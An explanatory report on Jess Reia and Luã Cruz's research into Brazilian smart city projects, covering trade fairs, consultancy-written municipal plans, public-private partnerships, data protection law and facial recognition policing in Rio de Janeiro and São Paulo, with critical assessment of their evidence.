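# Jess Reia's research on smart cities, urban data governance and surveillance

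## Who Jess Reia is and how the smart city research was done

Jess Reia, a technology policy scholar at the University of Virginia (UVA), studies who controls cities' data and digital equipment. Most of this work is about Brazil, and Reia wrote much of it with Luã Cruz, a researcher at the State University of Campinas. The two study the companies, consultancies and officials who promote "smart city" projects, and the groups who contest them. Reia has also worked on Montreal's data charter, a UN benchmark for cities, and licence plate cameras in the United States.

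Reia earned a first degree in public policy at the University of São Paulo, then a master's and a doctorate in communication at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. From 2011 to 2019, according to the University of Virginia's School of Data Science, they taught and managed projects at the Center for Technology and Society, a research centre at FGV Law School in Rio. They then spent two years at McGill University in Montreal on fellowships in night-time governance and open data. Reia is now an assistant professor of data science at UVA, jointly runs its Digital Technology for Democracy Lab, and holds an Andrew Carnegie fellowship for 2025–2027. Their 2025 book, *Urban Music Governance*, is about buskers who do their own data collection and lawmaking.

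### What "smart city" means

The term "smart city" has no agreed definition, but it usually covers projects that run city services with sensors, networks and large amounts of data. Habitat III's *Issue Paper on Smart Cities* (2015), a background paper for a UN conference, begins by acknowledging that many definitions exist and that different sectors understand the term differently. In the opening chapter of Reia and Belli's *Smart Cities no Brasil* (2021), Reia and Cruz recount that IBM registered "smarter cities" as a trademark in 2011, and that city governments, universities and civil society took up the idea afterwards. The term also has a narrower sense, based on certification. In 2022 São José dos Campos became the first Brazilian city to meet the criteria of the International Organization for Standardization and the World Council on City Data. But Simao and Santos (2022), in *Brazilian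 Smart Cities*, found many other cities working on digital projects that would let them use the label without certification, mostly in connectivity, transport, education and public safety.

Reia and Cruz study how the label is used. They treat the smart city as a technopolitical agenda, a continuing process in which actors, devices and politics reshape urban space. Researchers can then ask who brought a particular set of cameras to Curitiba, under what law, and who had a say, without having to settle whether the city is smart. In *Seeing through the Smart City Narrative*, the English version of the same chapter, Reia and Cruz (2021) call the agenda the physical "last mile" of internet governance, where rules about networks and data take effect in city streets.

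Reia and Cruz (2023), in *Cidades inteligentes no Brasil*, also argue that imprecise terms of corporate origin help to hide motives and keep power concentrated. Vague terms might do this by making it hard to show that a supplier failed to deliver a smart city. The 2021 chapter defines the agenda neutrally and then reports, from the fieldwork, that private firms mostly drive it. The 2023 article instead describes the agenda from the outset as shaped by corporate power. This makes a finding part of the definition, which a programme that civil servants designed with residents would barely fit.

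Four other terms recur throughout the work. Datafication means turning activities and places into data that someone can store, analyse and sell. Technosolutionism is the belief that technology alone can solve complex social problems. The right to the city, an idea that the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre put forward in 1968, is the claim that residents should share in shaping and using urban space; in Brazil it is an established cause in law and activism. Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and free expression, as they apply to digital technology. For years, urbanists debated the right to the city and digital policy specialists debated digital rights largely separately, and Reia and Cruz set out to join the two debates. When they are joined, a camera network in a square raises questions about privacy and also about who feels free to sit or protest there.

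### The quarrel with the New Urban Agenda

An early example of the criticism concerns the UN General Assembly's *New Urban Agenda* (2016), a set of guidelines for 20 years of urban planning. Governments adopted it in Quito that October at Habitat III, the UN conference on housing and sustainable urban development. Item 66 commits them to a smart-city approach. *New Urban Agenda Planning* (2016), by the international planners' society ISOCARP, lists the item among the environmental commitments, between natural resources and public spaces. The agenda did not ignore rights altogether, since it was the first of its kind to include the right to the city.

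In a 2019 text summarised in Reia and Cruz's 2023 article, Reia criticised the UN for adopting a concept led by corporate interests without thinking through digital rights, data protection, discrimination or accountability. The best evidence for this criticism is Issue Paper 21, the background paper mentioned above. According to Reia and Cruz's chapter in Reia and Belli, it presents smart cities as a viable option for the future and never mentions privacy, data governance or data protection. Its key words include "rights" and "social inclusion", but these are little help to an official who has to decide how long to keep the records of a public Wi-Fi network. The criticism therefore seems fair, although the omission of these topics from a preparatory paper does not show why they were left out.

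To explain this, Reia and Cruz cite the urban scholar Renato Balbim, who wrote in 2017 that technology companies strongly influenced what became of the agenda. They quote Balbim's count that 37 of the 141 exhibitors at the conference exhibition were international companies and banks with similar themes to promote. Balbim also counted 41 uses of the words "information", "communication" and "technology" in the final text, compared with 23 of "right".

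Both counts are weak evidence. Thirty-seven of 141 is only about a quarter, and renting a stand doesn't mean a company drafted any of the text. The word count compares three words with one, and the three often appear together. Thirteen uses of the stock phrase "information and communication technology" would account for 39 of the 41 occurrences. How often a text mentions rights also doesn't show how firmly it supports them. The drafting record would be much better evidence if it showed who proposed item 66, who objected and what changed as a result.

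The United Nations described the agenda at the time as a "shared vision" that does not bind states or city governments to specific targets. Item 66 therefore does not require mayors to buy anything, but it gives them and suppliers a respectable phrase to cite, which is roughly what Reia objects to.

### The Brazilian project

The research in Brazil began as an FGV project called "Discrimination and Data Control in Brazilian Smart Cities". Reia and Luca Belli conceived the project in 2017, coordinated it, and formally closed it in 2019. The Open Society Foundations, a private grant-making network, funded it. The 2021 chapter is based on fieldwork from March 2018 to June 2019. Reia and Cruz then continued the research. The 2023 article gives the research period as 2018 to 2021, and *Smart-Washing the City* (Reia and Cruz, 2025) gives it as 2018 to 2022. The publications therefore draw on the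 same growing body of material, and agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

Reia and Cruz interviewed researchers, civil servants, company representatives and trade fair organisers. The interviews were semi-structured, with set topics and room to follow up. They attended three of the largest smart city fairs as participant observers, one of them two years running, and spent a significant part of the grant on entrance fees. They also observed two control rooms, Rio's operations centre and the Instituto das Cidades Inteligentes in Curitiba. They analysed laws, charters and policy papers, and filed requests under the Access to Information Law of 2011 for documents that were not public.

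Their choice of cities changed along the way. The 2021 chapter takes São Paulo, Curitiba and Rio de Janeiro because they led the Connected Smart Cities ranking for 2017. By 2025 there were six cities and a new set of reasons:

| City | Why Reia and Cruz chose it (2025) |
|---|---|
| Juazeiro do Norte, Salvador, Vitória | Consultancies were leading the drafting of smart city master plans |
| Rio de Janeiro | Flagship operations centre; international award |
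| Curitiba | International award; host of a large fair |
| São Paulo | Host of large fairs |

All these criteria select places where the smart city industry was already highly visible. The 2017 ranking even shares its name and organisers with one of the fairs under study. Choosing cities this way is sensible for learning how the industry works, but six hand-picked cities are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common the same practices are among Brazil's 5,570 municipalities. The selection also leaves out towns that bought similar equipment quietly or turned it down.

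Reia and Cruz acknowledge part of this. In a note to the 2021 chapter, they say that the three cities do not reflect the whole country, and in the 2023 article they call their map of the actors exploratory. The 2025 article is less careful. It refers to a "growing number of municipalities" that hire consultancies to write their policies, but analyses three. Three cases can show that the practice exists and how it works, but not that it is growing. The article's methods section also does not state how many interviews the authors did or how they analysed them.

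Reia and Cruz state in their article that they take part in public hearings and campaigns on the technologies they study, and that ten years of this experience went into the article. Cruz's contact address in it belongs to Idec, a consumer institute that helped write an open letter calling for a global ban on facial recognition used for mass surveillance. This advocacy does not discredit the work, and it probably gave them knowledge that an outsider would lack. But it affects their choice of whom to quote and their reading of what a company wanted from a meeting with a mayor much more than it affects findings that anyone can check, such as whether a municipal law contains the word "privacy".

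### Municipal powers and public-private partnerships

Municipalities make most of Brazil's smart city policy because the federal system gives them political and administrative autonomy, including the power to legislate on matters of local interest. But most cannot prosper without state and federal money, so a supplier who offers financing along with the equipment is appealing.

The usual arrangement is the public-private partnership (PPP), a long contract under which a company finances or runs a public service. Brazilian governments had made such contracts for decades before Law 11,079 of 2004 regulated them. The chapter in Reia and Belli reports the arguments of Victor Antunes, a private consultant who favors PPPs. He argues that they bring in money that cities lack, and that putting one supplier in charge avoids the trouble of making different companies' systems work together. He also argues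 that they encourage the company to finish quickly, since the government pays only once the service is complete.

Henrique Frota of Instituto Pólis, a research and campaign organisation for the right to the city, told Reia and Cruz that the government's emphasis on public-private partnerships had been "disastrous". Frota argued that a partnership has to be profitable, and that its financial design then determines who gets served and how a development fits into the city. Reia and Cruz add that companies often approach mayors directly, so a city can acquire technology that its residents never discussed and would not have prioritised.

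The two sides disagree most about using a single supplier. Antunes sees it as a solution to incompatible systems, while Reia and Cruz warn in their 2025 article that PPPs and other procurement encourage proprietary systems that do not work with those of other suppliers. Both can be right, because the parts may work well together during the contract, and the city may discover only when it ends that it cannot change supplier. Whether this happens depends more on the contract's terms, such as those on open standards and data ownership, than on whether the contract is a PPP.

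### The data protection law and its regulator

Brazil's General Data Protection Law, the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018), covers both companies and public bodies. Most of it took effect in 2020, and fines became possible in August 2021. Chapter IV deals specifically with public bodies, which must also follow the law's general principles. A city must have a definite purpose for the personal data it processes, take no more than it needs, keep the data secure, avoid discrimination and tell people what it is doing with the data. President Michel Temer vetoed four provisions on how public authorities share data with one another, arguing largely that such sharing is routine and that government could not function without it.

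Reia and Cruz write that thousands of municipalities had not taken the first steps towards complying "years after" the law came into force, and that some smart city projects are "blatantly illegal", for instance because the city carried out no data protection impact assessment. They cite a 2021 survey for the first claim, but it can only cover the law's early period. They don't give enough legal argument for the second. Their own 2021 chapter says the regulator may request an impact report from public bodies, which is weaker than a standing duty to produce one.

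In 2021 that regulator, the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), looked weak. According to the chapter in Reia and Belli, it was under the Presidency for its first two years, after which the government could choose to make it independent. President Jair Bolsonaro had named three military men to its five-member board and given them the longest terms. The members of its advisory council had still not taken office in May 2021. Reia and Cruz also worried about a constitutional amendment then before Congress, which would make data protection a fundamental right but allow only federal legislation on it, stopping cities from writing their own rules. Some specialists welcomed this because companies could otherwise settle wherever the rules were lightest. Others answered that much of the daily handling of data takes place in cities. Congress passed the amendment in February 2022, according to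 a timeline by the regulator's then president, Ortunho Junior (2025).

The 2021 account of the regulator's legal status is out of date. ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) describes how that status changed. At first the authority made its own technical decisions but depended on the Presidency for its budget and administration. In 2022, still under Bolsonaro, it became a separate legal entity with administrative autonomy. A provisional measure turned it into a regulatory agency in September 2025, and Congress confirmed this by law in February 2026. It is now called the National Data Protection Agency, keeps the same initials, and is attached to the Ministry of Justice. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) grants it functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy.

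The ANPD's capacity has grown more slowly than its standing. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores*, reports that staff rose from 50 in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, but most were on loan from other bodies or on temporary contracts. The first public examination for permanent posts, initially 50, will take place in 2027, according to Gullino (2026), in *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas*. By October 2026, the regulator had finished eight of the 36 sanction cases it had opened since November 2020. It does investigate cities, including the municipality of Feira de Santana, in Bahia, over the disclosure of personal information about more than 600 people with HIV or other health conditions.

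Queiroz also lists the regulations that the agency has yet to complete, including the detailed rules on how public bodies may share personal data with each other and with private companies. The LGPD's general duties apply in the meantime, but a city that wants to give its camera or Wi-Fi records to a contractor has no specific federal regulation to follow.

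## Trade fairs and privately written city plans in Brazil

Reia and Cruz describe a contract that gives a company control of a city's cameras or Wi-Fi as the end of a longer process, which they call smart-washing. They define this in their 2025 article as the privatisation of city services and digital infrastructure under the label "smart". They adapted the word from "greenwashing", which means advertising products as better for the environment than they are, and "ethics washing", its equivalent in the technology industry. They compare smart-washing to the earlier privatisation of telecommunications, in which companies took over public networks under long contracts, and which they consider less opaque.

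Reia and Cruz describe a rough sequence that they put together from several places, without documenting all the stages in any one city. Mayors visit a trade fair, or see their city's position in a ranking, and come to want smart city technology. A consultancy offers to write a plan, which becomes municipal law and lets private firms run data projects in the city. A company then signs a contract, often a public-private partnership (PPP), to operate something like public Wi-Fi or facial recognition cameras for decades and to exploit the data.

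The comparison with greenwashing is also inexact. A firm that greenwashes makes a misleading claim about its product, whereas smart street lights may work exactly as advertised and still be privately controlled. The label would hide the transfer of control. A convincing case of smart-washing therefore needs evidence that a city gave up control of something and that the word "smart" kept people from noticing.

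Reia and Cruz sorted the participants into four groups: companies, public bodies, civil society and universities. The companies range from multinationals such as Huawei, Cisco, IBM and Engie to local suppliers and consultancies. The public bodies include ministries, city halls, development banks and utilities, and they both sponsor the fairs and buy the products. The map is a useful directory, but it does not measure how much money or influence each participant has.

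### The fairs

Reia and Cruz chose three fairs where all these groups could in principle meet.

| Fair | Organiser | Sponsors and supporters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart City Expo Curitiba (2018 and 2019) | iCities, with the trade fair company Fira Barcelona | Federal and state governments, state utilities, Cisco, Mastercard, Huawei | Free exhibition; about R$1,200 for talks and workshops |
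| Smart City Business America (São Paulo, 2018) | An institute of the same name | Microsoft, Cisco, Intel, Engie, federal government | No free area; higher prices than Curitiba |
| Connected Smart Cities (São Paulo, 2018) | The publishers of the ranking of the same name | Philips, Engie, a federal industrial development agency | Prices similar to the others; open call for papers |

A representative of one of the Curitiba organisers told Reia and Cruz that the company had made its agreement with Fira Barcelona in 2017 and then persuaded the city to host the event. The city's mayor gave the opening speech.

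A ticket to the talks in Curitiba cost more than the 2019 monthly minimum wage of R$998. Professional trade fairs are often expensive, and employers usually pay, but the price matters more here because governments conducted public business at these events. At the Curitiba fair, officials signed state tax incentives for electric vehicles. At the 2015 Smart City Business America fair, according to the chapter in Reia and Belli, mayors and companies signed a document on strengthening public-private partnerships and then presented it to the UN's housing agency.

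Reia and Cruz also counted speakers and found that between 70% and 74% were men. They saw little participation by Black, Indigenous or LGBTQIA+ people. They acknowledge that a speaker's gender identity can't be reliably determined from a programme. The same chapter reports that women governed only 11.7% of Brazilian municipalities in 2018, so the proportion of men was lower among the speakers than among the mayors the fairs courted. The absence of civil society is a more specific criticism. Henrique Frota of Instituto Pólis told Reia and Cruz that the fairs were "shielded events" where groups like Pólis were never included in the discussion. But the first reason Frota gave for staying away was that Pólis already had too much work, and Connected Smart Cities did accept proposals from researchers and other specialists.

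The Curitiba fair also had what its own materials called a VIP room, where only mayors and companies could talk and negotiate. Reia and Cruz state in a note to their 2023 article that they did not learn what anyone said there. The room is evidence that the organisers offered private access to mayors as part of the event, but not that any mayor agreed to buy anything. Comparing the contracts that cities signed before and after their mayors attended would be a reasonable test, which Reia and Cruz do not attempt.

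The evidence on rankings has a similar gap. Mayors or their representatives came to Connected Smart Cities to collect prizes, so they evidently valued the recognition, but Reia and Cruz quote no mayor who bought equipment to move up the list. Positions also changed a lot within two years, with Rio de Janeiro falling from third in 2017 to fourteenth in 2019 and Campinas, in São Paulo state, rising from eighth to first. Cities' infrastructure rarely changes that quickly, and a mayor who bought cameras to gain a few places might have lost those places the following year.

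### Juazeiro do Norte

Juazeiro do Norte, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, was the first Brazilian municipality to pass a smart city law. The proposal came from SPIn, a São Paulo consultancy that took part in the fairs. SPIn offered to carry out feasibility studies and design a public-private partnership, and the city authorised it to do so in December 2017. In June 2018 the council passed Complementary Law 117, which includes a smart city master plan that SPIn played a large part in writing.

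The 2025 article describes the plan as involving "a significant financial commitment" of R$1.2 million and calls Juazeiro the first city to purchase such a plan. The 2023 article gives a fuller and rather different account. SPIn would be reimbursed only if the city used its studies and held a tender for the PPP, and the winning company would pay the money as a condition of signing the contract. The city therefore took little financial risk, but SPIn had a strong reason to recommend a PPP whether or not one suited Juazeiro. This conflict of interest is a better objection than the size of the fee, though Reia and Cruz do not develop it.

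The plan covers street lighting, transport, sanitation and public Wi-Fi, and it provides for advisory councils. Article 28 deals with a control centre for security and other services. Article 29 allows the city to finance its projects through data mining, advertising or charges to users. The terms "privacy" and "data protection" do not appear in the text. The council passed the plan two months before the LGPD, which may partly explain the omission. However, Simao and Santos report that Vinhedo, near São Paulo, passed Brazil's first municipal data protection law the same year, so the subject was not new to local politicians.

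According to Reia and Cruz, the city held no public consultation on the plan. It did hold one on the PPP, with a public hearing on 31 July 2018 and a month for comments from 5 November, according to *Juazeiro do Norte em Desenvolvimento*, a city official's slide presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress. Residents could respond to the proposed contract only after the council had passed the law behind it.

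Under the proposed PPP, one company would replace every street lamp with an LED within 15 months and connect the lamps to a network. It would install cameras at about 310 points, with software to analyse the video, and licence plate readers on the main roads into the city. It would also run public Wi-Fi, a control centre and ten charging stations for electric cars. The city needed approval from the state audit court before holding a tender.

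Almost five years after the law passed, Reia and Cruz found that the city had not carried out the planned projects. The explanations included problems at the audit court, the pandemic and a change of government. No service had passed to a private company under the plan, so Juazeiro is not yet an example of privatisation, but it shows a company with a financial interest helping to write municipal law, which is serious in itself. The case is also poor evidence of concealment, since the PPP appears in large letters on the official's slides, beside the words "smart city". The audit court's role counts against the 2025 article's suggestion that such partnerships often escape public oversight.

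### Salvador and Vitória

The Salvador Smart City Consortium won an open tender for a smart city plan for Salvador, the capital of Bahia, in December 2019. It received R$4.5 million to assess the city's technology, identify its needs and propose how to govern the projects. The city launched the plan in May 2022 but had not made it public when Reia and Cruz submitted their 2023 article.

Slides from NIC.br, the organisation that manages Brazil's internet domain names, describe a 30-year plan for Salvador with finance from CAF, a Latin American development bank. It includes a fibre-optic network, 1,000 Wi-Fi hotspots and connections for 1,000 municipal buildings such as schools and clinics. Salvador, unlike Juazeiro, started to build. The city began work in 2022 on 800 km of fibre as part of its smart city project, according to Prefeitura de Salvador's *Relatorio Atividades 2022* (2025).

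Whether this amounts to privatisation depends on who owns the fibre, who operates it and on what terms. A city-owned network would be public investment, even if consultants planned it. Reia and Cruz's complaint about top-down planning has better support. In *Analysis of Salvador's Smart City Technology Masterplan (PDTCI)*, Carneiro and Giacaglia compared the plan with an international standard for smart city indicators and concluded that it reproduced a typical technocratic approach behind its claims to innovation. *Planejando a Cidade Inteligente*, by Swiatek, Facchina and colleagues (2022), is more sympathetic. It presents the drafting of the plan as a source of lessons for other cities and calls the search for innovative management an "imperative", but it was published by CAF and so is not an outside assessment.

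Vitória, the capital of Espírito Santo, hired the Smart City Business America Institute without a tender, under a legal exception. The institute, which also organises the fair of that name, completed the plan in 2020, and the city published it. Reia and Cruz do not report what Vitória did with the plan afterwards, so the case mainly shows how the city chose its adviser. Hiring without a tender can be a bad idea even when it is lawful, particularly when the adviser's members are mostly companies interested in the smart city market.

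The two capitals also competed for prestige. The 2023 article cites a 2020 newspaper headline that Salvador would be the first state capital with a technology master plan, and an announcement from Vitória's city hall the same year that Vitória was the first capital to complete one.

### Shared owners and "orchestrated action"

Using a public company database, Reia and Cruz found that SPIn, the Salvador consortium and the Smart City Business America Institute shared business partners. They conclude that private agents engaged in "orchestrated action" that ignored Brazil's tradition of participatory policymaking.

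The overlap is probably the most important thing they found about the plans. People connected with a trade fair for mayors were also connected with the firms that sold plans to mayors, which makes the first steps of the smart-washing process much more plausible. But neither article names the shared partners or gives the size of their stakes. "Orchestrated" could mean only that a group of business people sold similar services to several cities, as consultants normally do. To show something worse, we would need to know, for example, whether related firms bid against each other in Salvador, or whether Vitória's officials knew about the connections when they skipped the tender.

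The finding further weakens the 2025 article's claim that the practice is growing. If the same people were behind all three plans, the cases are not independent and may show only how one network of consultants found three customers.

Reia and Cruz offer Campinas as a counter-example. Its government led the writing of a strategic plan and accepted public comments by email for almost two months in early 2019. The plan covers privacy, data protection and cybersecurity, and favours open-source software. In the 2021 chapter, Reia and Cruz suggest that wider participation can change how a city deals with data. This is plausible, but the LGPD passed between the Juazeiro law and the Campinas consultation, and might have led Campinas to include data protection anyway. Campinas also came first in the 2019 Connected Smart Cities ranking, so a city didn't need a privately written plan to rank well.

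### The dispute over PPPs

The consultant Victor Antunes argues for PPPs on the grounds of finance, integration and speed, while Frota warns that profitability decides who gets served. The Juazeiro proposal is detailed enough to test both claims, at least on paper.

The PPP would have let the city obtain equipment without paying the full cost upfront. The city would still have paid the company a fee, reduced by up to 15% if the company missed its performance targets. In 2025, Reia and Cruz describe the reverse arrangement, in which a company pays the government to operate digital services. The official's presentation mentioned the street lighting tax as a possible source of funds. Residents would eventually have borne much of the cost, so Antunes's argument is about when they pay.

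Antunes's case looks strongest on integration. The lamps, cameras and Wi-Fi would have shared posts and a network, and the city would have had one company to hold responsible when they failed. His argument about speed looks weaker, because the 15-month deadline for the lamps, though ambitious, would have started only after years of studies and approvals. Antunes could fairly answer that he meant only the speed of the work, but a mayor with a four-year term also has to count the time before it starts.

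Frota's warning about who gets served fits the proposal's additional sources of income much better than its core, which covered all the street lamps and placed cameras throughout the city. A contract can require a company to serve places where it would not otherwise make money. According to the slides from the Câmara dos Deputados, the additional sources included advertisements on lamp posts, marketing to Wi-Fi users, sponsorship of the network's name and "Big Data Analytics". People would log in to the Wi-Fi through the city's app, and 15% of the additional income would go to a municipal development fund.

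That list is good evidence for Reia and Cruz's claim that firms in these projects often see personal data as a source of revenue. The company would not necessarily have sold information about identifiable people, since it could have analysed only totals, such as the number of visitors to a square. But a company that earns money from analytics has a reason to collect more data than the Wi-Fi service needs, and the master plan contained no privacy rules to prevent this.

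### Lobbying

Reia and Cruz describe lobbying as unregulated in Brazil and see it as another way for companies to shape smart city policy. Their main example is the parliamentary front, a cross-party group of legislators with a shared interest. The 2021 chapter describes one for "smart and human cities", created in 2016 with 257 members. The front sought looser rules for public-private partnerships and possible tax exemptions. Another front for smart cities followed in March 2022.

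Official fronts receive no public money and have few powers beyond requesting meeting rooms. Reia and Cruz write that companies and interest groups often support them, sometimes financially, and so gain access to legislators. This may well be true of the two smart city fronts, but Reia and Cruz rely on reporting about fronts in general and do not trace a payment to either one. The 2016 front was also not very successful. When it expired in January 2019, all four smart city bills it supported were still before Congress, and they remained there when the chapter appeared in 2021.

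Calling lobbying "unregulated" was also slightly too broad by the time of the later articles. Decree 10,889 of December 2021 required officials in the federal executive to publish their meetings with representatives of private interests. But it did not cover Congress or city halls, so it would not have made the meetings in the VIP room in Curitiba public. The Chamber of Deputies passed a wider lobbying bill in November 2022 and sent it to the Senate.

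### The Brazilian Charter for Smart Cities

While consultants were selling plans to cities, the federal Ministry of Regional Development led the drafting of a public set of principles, the Brazilian Charter for Smart Cities, in 2019 and 2020 under a cooperation agreement with Germany. Simao and Santos count three rounds of consultation and 163 recommendations. They call the effort remarkable because the government of the time repeatedly obstructed civil society's participation in policy councils, and they suggest that German support may partly explain it. In a foreword to the Charter, the director of the German development agency GIZ in Brazil called it a "truly public" agenda.

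The industry also took part in drafting the charter, in this case alongside its critics. According to Araújo (2021), in *Carta Brasileira para Cidades Inteligentes*, a presentation to a congressional hearing, the process began in Curitiba in March 2019 and involved more than 300 people from over 150 institutions. These included iCities, which co-organised the Curitiba fair, as well as universities, city associations and digital rights groups such as Article 19 and InternetLab.

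The Charter's definition of smart cities includes using technology to solve concrete problems, reduce inequality and improve everyone's quality of life, while handling data safely and responsibly. Its goals include transparent data governance and a stronger role for public authorities in managing the effects of digital change. Recommendation 4.3.2 encourages governments to use participatory methods when they write laws, especially on new technologies they have not yet regulated. Juazeiro's plan had no public consultation and did not mention privacy, so it would have done badly by these standards.

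Yet Araújo presented the plan to the hearing as a source of lessons for Bill 976/2021, a proposed national smart cities policy, and said it was fully consistent with one of the bill's chapters. A Michel Araújo is also the municipal contact on the Juazeiro PPP slides. The use of an unbuilt plan as a model for national legislation is a better reason for concern than anything that happened in Juazeiro. *Smart city*, a review of research on the social risks of such projects, describes the bill as still before the Chamber of Deputies.

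The Charter's recommendations do not bind cities, and Simao and Santos found that cities fell far short of them. In research with Article 19 and the policy institute LAPIN, InternetLab found that many municipal technology agreements were not public and that contracts often lacked specific rules on data. Several requests for information went unanswered or got incomplete replies. Almost no authorities reported assessing the effects of their projects on data protection or human rights. These findings, which come from outside Reia and Cruz's own fieldwork, support their complaints about secrecy and missing assessments.

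SEPPI's *Nota Tecnica Manual 001 2025* (2025), from the federal secretariat for investment partnerships, draws on the Charter and existing federal policy to set out guidelines for officials and others who design smart city concessions and PPPs at federal and local level. The federal government has therefore kept the kind of contract that Frota called disastrous, but is trying to influence its terms before a city puts it out to tender.

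## Surveillance in Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo, and the campaign against it

Juazeiro do Norte never installed its planned cameras, so Brazil's two largest cities offer better evidence of what smart city surveillance does. Rio de Janeiro started first, as it prepared to host the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics. Mayor Eduardo Paes enlisted IBM to build a R$14 million operations centre (COR), a control room that combines data from more than 30 municipal departments. According to Reia and Cruz's 2025 article, the city promised that COR would monitor Rio in real time and predict problems that needed a quick response. In 2013 Rio won the city category of the World Smart City Awards. The award came from Fira Barcelona, which later co-organised the Curitiba fair, so it is better evidence of the industry's approval than of the centre's performance.

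The Olympics left Rio with debts and corruption scandals. A right-wing mayor, elected in 2016, dropped many of COR's data projects. Budget cuts and a new focus on public security and order made COR less useful as a general command centre. Facial recognition spread through the city over the next few years, and Reia and Cruz report that it led to false matches and wrongful arrests. Paes was later elected mayor again and spent the first day of the new term, 1 January 2021, at COR.

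### From traffic cameras to policing

Equipment for monitoring traffic and floods can become a policing tool fairly easily, because the cameras, cables and screens are already there and a new mayor can give the operators different instructions. A city can also add software that recognises faces or licence plates without replacing all the existing equipment. In their chapter in Reia and Belli, Luisa Cruz Lobato, Pedro Augusto Francisco and Louise Marie Hurel give a mild example from the pandemic, when Rio used its traffic cameras to monitor social distancing. They also found that traffic cameras are seldom much help against crime because of their position and technical quality, and that most cameras in Brazil have too low a resolution for facial recognition to work well.

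But Rio's facial recognition doesn't seem to have grown out of COR in this way. The military police, a state force that patrols the streets, ran the 2019 pilot with Huawei software, and their camera network dated back to the 2007 Pan American Games. Reia and Cruz don't show that the police system used COR's data or equipment, although their account moves from COR's turn to security to the spread of facial recognition, which makes the two seem connected.

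The pilot used no public money, so facial recognition was in use on the streets before anyone had to justify it in a budget. The police wanted to test different products and perhaps buy one later. The pilot covered Copacabana, Maracanã and the area around Santos Dumont airport. Lobato and colleagues point out that Copacabana is far from being one of Rio's most violent neighbourhoods, and that police rarely install such cameras in poor or violent ones. They suggest that the aim may partly be to control who moves through tourist and business areas. The locations also fit a simpler explanation, that the police wanted to reassure tourists.

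From March to October 2019, the Rio system contributed to 63 arrests and found two missing people. Salvador's system, run by the state of Bahia, had led to 80 arrests by November that year. Campinas had tested its system only on photographs of municipal employees who volunteered. The chapter mentions false matches in Rio, but neither it nor Reia and Cruz give a number. The 63 arrests are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the system was, and no evidence of how it performs today.

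### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition compares the faces in a video feed with a watch list, usually of people wanted by the courts. The software turns each face into a set of measurements and scores how closely they resemble those of each photograph on the list. In Smart Sampa, São Paulo's municipal camera programme, a high enough score alerts an operator in the city guard. According to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência*, the city's first report on the system, the operator compares the images, watches the video and checks that the arrest warrant is still active. If these checks confirm the alert, a patrol stops the person. Anyone the guards identify as the fugitive, or cannot safely rule out, goes to a police station, where officers check official records and sometimes fingerprints.

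The score measures resemblance, so a score of 92% does not mean a 92% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. The number of errors also depends on the length of the list. If an innocent passer-by has a chance *p* of falsely matching each photograph, and the list holds *N* photographs, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent. This is roughly *Np* when *Np* is small. São Paulo's list held about 172,000 faces in late 2025. Even if *p* were one in a billion, about one innocent passer-by in 5,800 would set off a false alert. Raising the required score reduces *p*, but the system then misses more of the people on the list.

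In their 2023 article, Reia and Cruz cite research to argue that misidentification affects Black and transgender people most and that the technology reproduces a binary view of gender. They also point to the history of violence in Brazilian police stops, which makes a false match more dangerous than the error rate alone would indicate. That danger would remain even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

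Reia and Cruz did not test any systems and take their evidence of errors from other researchers. The argument about binary gender applies most directly to software that guesses whether a face is male or female. It applies less directly to software that searches for particular people, although an old photograph could still cause problems for someone who has since transitioned.

### Smart Sampa's record

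Critics objected to Smart Sampa before it began. The opening speaker at a city council hearing (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, 2022) expressed great concern about a plan for at least 20,000 cameras that would supposedly spot suspicious behaviour as well as wanted people. Reia and Cruz cite a council hearing on the subject that year as an example of the hearings they took part in.

São Paulo started using facial recognition in November 2024. The city's first transparency report and its *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* cover the first year. Both come with the guards' operating procedure and a data protection impact assessment, which is more than InternetLab could get from most of the authorities it asked about their projects.

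| Outcome | Nov 2024–May 2025 | May–Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped after an alert | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested on a warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Released at the station: warrant no longer valid | 53 | 88 |
| Released at the station: faulty record | 6 | 5 |
| Released at the station: mistaken face match | 23 | 36 |

Police stations released 211 people in the first year, about 8% of those stopped. Two-thirds of them had warrants that were no longer valid but that the courts had not removed from the national database. The city blames the courts, but it shares some of the responsibility, because many of these old warrants might never have led to a stop if cameras had not been searching for the people named in them.

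AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026) describes two such errors. Armed police burst into a mental health centre during a therapy session and handcuffed a patient, who spent hours at the station before officers found that the warrant had lapsed. An 80-year-old pensioner spent hours under arrest because the system had confused him with a rapist. Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, told AFP that "no one remained imprisoned by mistake". That may be true, but it ignores the harm of spending hours in custody.

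The city raised the required similarity score from 90% to 92% and says this significantly reduced false positives. But mistaken matches rose from 1.8% of stops to 2.7%. The city attributes the rise partly to the growth of the watch list, from about 80,000 faces to 172,000, and of the camera network, from 21,310 cameras to 40,000. The arithmetic above supports this explanation, though some of the rise could also be chance, since the numbers are small. Despite this expansion, arrests grew by only 4% between the two periods.

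Later figures also suggest diminishing returns. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*, from around October 2026, gives a total of 3,629 fugitives and 50,000 cameras. If the city counted the same way throughout, it caught about 1,280 fugitives in the eleven months after the second report, or fewer than 120 a month, compared with almost 200 a month in the first year. The city may have first caught the fugitives who were easiest to find.

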